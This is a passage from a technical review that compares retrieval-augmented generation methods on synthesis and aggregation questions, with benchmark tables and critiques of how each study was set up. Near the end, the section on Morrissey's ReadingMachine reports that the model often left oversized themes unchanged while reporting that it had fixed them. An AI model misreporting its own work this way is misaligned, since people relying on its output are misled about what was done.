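| ScalableRAG, no index | 72% | 56% |
| S-RAG, inferred schema | 36% | 47% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 33% | 20% |
| Vector RAG | 31% | 14% |
| GraphRAG | 1% | 1% |

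The improvement seems to come from saving the sets. When the researchers kept the pattern search but removed the saved sets, the score on the 50 hotels fell from 72% to 38%.

The gaps to the other systems call for some caution. The hotel descriptions were generated from a table, so they are regular enough for text patterns to work well. Vector RAG's 14% is partly due to its set-up, because Koshorek and colleagues got 33% from it on the same 350 hotels with a much larger embedding model and o3. GraphRAG's score is about two correct answers on each version. It also scored less than half as much as vector RAG on the MuSiQue multi-hop questions, so its set-up may be at fault too. The paper does not say which search mode GraphRAG used. HippoRAG 2 is a better comparison, since it did well on the multi-hop questions but still fell far behind on the hotels. The study did not test RAPTOR.

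The differences were smaller on 100 questions about transcripts of US congressional hearings. Some questions concern a single hearing and others the whole collection. ScalableRAG scored 82% without an index, HippoRAG 2 scored 76%, and vector RAG scored 71%.

Without an index, ScalableRAG needs no preparation, but the agent takes several steps per question, and the researchers don't claim that a question costs less than with other agents. With the light index, preparing five million documents took less than 20 minutes, and answering a question took about 15 seconds. That test used multi-hop questions, so it doesn't show whether aggregation works at that scale. Because ScalableRAG works with sets of documents, it is awkward to use when one document describes many of the items to be counted. The program applies each pattern to every document in a set, but a pattern can miss items that a person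 would include.

### What has been tried for open-ended questions

Counting entries in a column or matching a pattern cannot answer a question about why a city abandoned its tram. The table lists the remedies researchers have tried for questions like this and how far they have tested them.

| Remedy | Tested on synthesis questions | Compared with GraphRAG, RAPTOR or HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Combining vector and graph retrieval | yes, on summarisation | yes |
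| Repeated search by an agent | yes, but without graph-based indexes | yes, but only on factual and multi-hop questions |
| Choosing passages for joint coverage | yes | no |
| A second draft from the same passages | yes | no |
| Reading the whole corpus and checking for omissions | one demonstration, no coverage scores | no |

The simplest remedy is to give the answer model what both vector RAG and GraphRAG retrieve, since one may find a point that the other misses. In the MultiHop-RAG tests by Han and colleagues described earlier, the combination beat GraphRAG alone by 6.4 points with a large answer model but did not help a small one. Extra length probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because vector RAG only matched GraphRAG when given the same amount of text. However, the combined text would be longer still, at roughly 13,400 tokens if nothing was cut.

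Han and colleagues found that the combination helped little on summarisation, which is closer to synthesis. They also found that retrieving more chunks did not raise vector RAG's overlap with human summaries. The combination requires a full GraphRAG index as well as the longer prompt, which the evidence doesn't justify for synthesis questions.

### Searching again

An agent can read the first results, notice what is missing and search for it. In the tram archive, an agent that reads about a route under Castle Hill could then search for Castle Hill and find the ground survey. HippoRAG would follow the same link through its graph, but the agent finds it while answering, so nobody has to build a graph beforehand.

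*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents make graphs unnecessary by connecting the same agents to different indexes and asking them factual and multi-hop questions. The table shows results for GraphSearch, an agent that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for each and checks whether it has enough evidence. The answer model is Qwen2.5 7B, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the right string.

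| Index and search | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, one search | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| Vector, agent | 38% | 47% | 13% |
| GraphRAG, agent | 42% | 72% | 47% |
| RAPTOR, agent | 40% | 71% | 55% |
| HippoRAG 2, agent | 59% | 80% | 55% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents narrow the gap between vector RAG and graph-based systems but that graphs are still better for multi-hop questions. The experiment supports neither conclusion well. Vector RAG had to search a full copy of Wikipedia from 2018, while the graph and tree indexes contained only the passages supplied with the test questions. Finding the right passage is far easier in the smaller collection, whatever the index. The reported gap on multi-hop questions also narrowed by only 0.6 points. The best graph-based system led vector RAG by 27.2 points with one search and by an average of 26.6 points with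 the two agents that needed no training.

Comparisons on the same collection are more useful. Of the three systems in this report, HippoRAG 2 gave the agent its best results on two of the multi-hop sets and was level with RAPTOR on the third. With the vector index, the agent doubled the score on HotpotQA but lowered it on MuSiQue. The HotpotQA gain may partly come from longer answers, which are more likely to contain the right string. On F1, which penalises extra words, the agent scored 6 on HotpotQA, while a single search scored 20.

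In the same study, building an index with GPT-4o mini cost $2.85 per million tokens of text for HippoRAG 2, $6.38 for RAPTOR and $13.19 for GraphRAG. RAPTOR's higher cost than HippoRAG 2 is surprising, because RAPTOR used fewer tokens in the measurements described earlier.

The best evidence on repeated search for synthesis questions comes from Samuel and colleagues, though they did not test any graph-based index. They had four systems write reports for 19 detailed requests, using more than ten million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. Each system could use 50 documents and wrote its reports with Llama 70B. A key point counted only if the report cited a document that contained it. The averages below are over 15 retrieval set-ups.

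| How the system searches | Average coverage | With the weakest retriever | With the retriever that suited one query best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 56% | 45% | 61% |
| Three queries | 56% | 53% | 60% |
| Ten queries, written in advance | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| Repeated search, looking for gaps | 54% | 49% | 55% |

Repeated search had the lowest average coverage, despite being the most expensive to run. Writing ten different queries at the start worked better, especially with the weakest retriever, BM25. With a good retriever, one query did just as well. The systems also organise and write their reports differently, so the number of searches may not explain all the differences. The ranking changed under a second scoring method, which did not require a citation. The ten-query system came last with 70%, and the other three scored 73% or 74%.

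### Choosing passages that complement one another

Top-k retrieval wastes places on repeated points, as in the tram example. Tu and colleagues built a selector that instead chooses documents by what they add to one another. A language model splits the question into ten sub-questions, and a smaller model predicts which of 100 candidate documents answer each one. The program then repeatedly adds the document that answers the most unanswered sub-questions.

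For the tram question, one sub-question might be whether the route had engineering problems. The ground survey answers this and the fourth report on the cost overrun does not, so the survey is selected instead, even though its embedding is less similar to the original question.

The method put more varied documents near the top of the list. But its ten retrieved documents contained only 77% of the key points, compared with 76% for a retriever trained for coverage. The answers didn't reliably improve either. Their coverage rose from 24% to 27% on one collection, which could be due to chance, and fell by 2.4 percentage points on another. Across both collections, the difference was 0.3 percentage points.

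Most of the remaining problem is predicting which document answers which sub-question. Replacing the generated sub-questions with the true key points barely improved the ranking, but replacing the predictions with reference labels improved it a lot. As described earlier, though, even choosing documents with the reference labels did not raise answer coverage.

### How far retrieval coverage predicts answer coverage

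That result seems to conflict with Samuel and colleagues' finding that coverage in the retrieved documents predicts coverage in the answer, but their correlations help to reconcile the two. The table shows how evidence recall in the top 20 documents correlates with answer coverage. The "per question" columns treat each combination of question and retrieval set-up as one data point. The "per set-up" columns first average each of the 15 set-ups over all questions.

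| How the system searches | Report requests, per question | Report requests, per set-up | Short questions, per question | Short questions, per set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Three queries | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Ten queries, written in advance | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Repeated search | 0.22 | 0.16 | – | – |

When a system searches only once, a retriever with better average recall usually leads to better average coverage. For a single question, recall predicts coverage only weakly. A correlation of 0.49 means that evidence recall accounts for about a quarter of the variation in answer coverage (0.49² = 0.24), and 0.22 means about a twentieth. With only 15 set-ups, per-set-up correlations below about 0.5 could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that recall and coverage are linked when a system searches repeatedly. An agent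 that rewrites its queries can partly make up for a poor retriever and may also fail to benefit from a good one.

Coverage can also improve much less than recall, even when the two are highly correlated. On the report requests, evidence recall rose from 55% in the set-up with the lowest recall to 87% in the one with the highest. Coverage rose from 45% to 57% with one query, and from 57% to 60% with ten. So with one query, each extra 10 points of recall came with fewer than 4 extra points of coverage on average.

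At that rate, the 9-point recall gain from ideal selection in Tu and colleagues' test should have added about 3 points to answer coverage, which a test with 54 questions can easily miss. The two studies are therefore compatible, and both suggest that a modest improvement in retrieval will add little to answer coverage.

The link between evidence recall and coverage can even reverse when the model can write about the subject from memory. Samuel and colleagues also tested articles written from videos of major news events. Across ten retrieval set-ups, better evidence recall correlated with more accurate articles (0.65) but with lower coverage (−0.54). They think the model wrote much of the content from memory and used the videos mainly to check it.

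### A second draft from the same passages

If the answer model leaves out evidence it has already received, rereading that evidence may help more than another search. Tu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write an answer from ten documents, criticise that answer and name the documents it had underused. The model then wrote a new answer from the same ten documents, with the underused ones named in the prompt.

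| Draft | Answer coverage | Vital points fully stated | Sentences that the cited documents support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27% | 34% | 70% |
| Second | 29% | 41% | 65% |
| Third | 31% | 42% | 66% |

The gains in coverage after two rewrites were statistically significant. A further rewrite lowered coverage slightly. The new drafts could be longer, at about 18 sentences instead of 12, but length doesn't seem to explain the gains, because asking for 18 sentences in the first draft did not raise coverage. One rewrite also raised coverage by about 4 points on the second collection.

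Pointing the model to documents worked better than supplying the missing content. When the prompt included the text of the missed key points, the model stated far more of them, but the share of sentences with support fell from 70% to 41% because the model was repeating points it could not trace to a document. A real system also wouldn't have the list of missed points.

Each rewrite needs one model call to criticize the draft and another to write the new one, both with the retrieved text in the prompt. Rewriting needs no new index, so a team could add it to GraphRAG, RAPTOR or HippoRAG, but nobody in these studies has tried that. A stronger model may use more of the evidence in its first draft and so gain less from rewriting.

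### Reading everything and checking for omissions

Retrieval can't miss a document if a model reads all of them. Direct summarisation, which Edge and colleagues used as a comparison for GraphRAG, already does this, but it has no step that checks whether a point has dropped out along the way. Morrissey (2026), in *ReadingMachine*, adds one. The user first writes a set of research questions, and the system then works through these steps:

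1. A language model reads every chunk and lists each claim that bears on the questions, in one or two sentences. It then rereads each document once for every question, looking for arguments that span several chunks.
2. A program groups similar claims by their embeddings. The model summarises the groups and uses the summaries to propose themes.
3. The model assigns every claim to one or more themes and writes a text for each theme.
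4. The model compares each text with the list of claims assigned to it. It rewrites the text to include any claim that is missing.
5. The model revises the themes, and the process repeats until it finds no obvious improvement.

In the tram archive, the list would contain a claim such as "the survey found unstable ground under Castle Hill". If the text on engineering problems left it out, the check in step 4 would catch the omission. GraphRAG's global search has no such list, so it can't detect when a point is dropped from a partial answer. However, the check can only restore claims that the model extracted in step 1.

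Morrissey ran the system on 152 documents about industrial policy and obtained more than 17,500 claims, or about 115 per document. At that scale, some themes had so many missing claims that the rewritten text exceeded the model's output limit. When the prompt told the model to split these themes, it often returned them unchanged and reported that it had fixed them. Repeated rewriting also removed about a third of the cited sources from the final text, and asking the model to put them back restored only about a third of the missing ones. Having the model write small, specific edits for a program to apply worked better.

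Reading this way takes a lot of compute. With five research questions, the model goes through the corpus about six times before it writes anything. A new question requires new extraction, while GraphRAG can reuse its summaries. The extra processing may be acceptable for a legal or policy review that people will rely on for months. Morrissey did not compare the system with any form of RAG or score the result against a list of key points, so we don't know how many of the 17,500 claims the final text contains.
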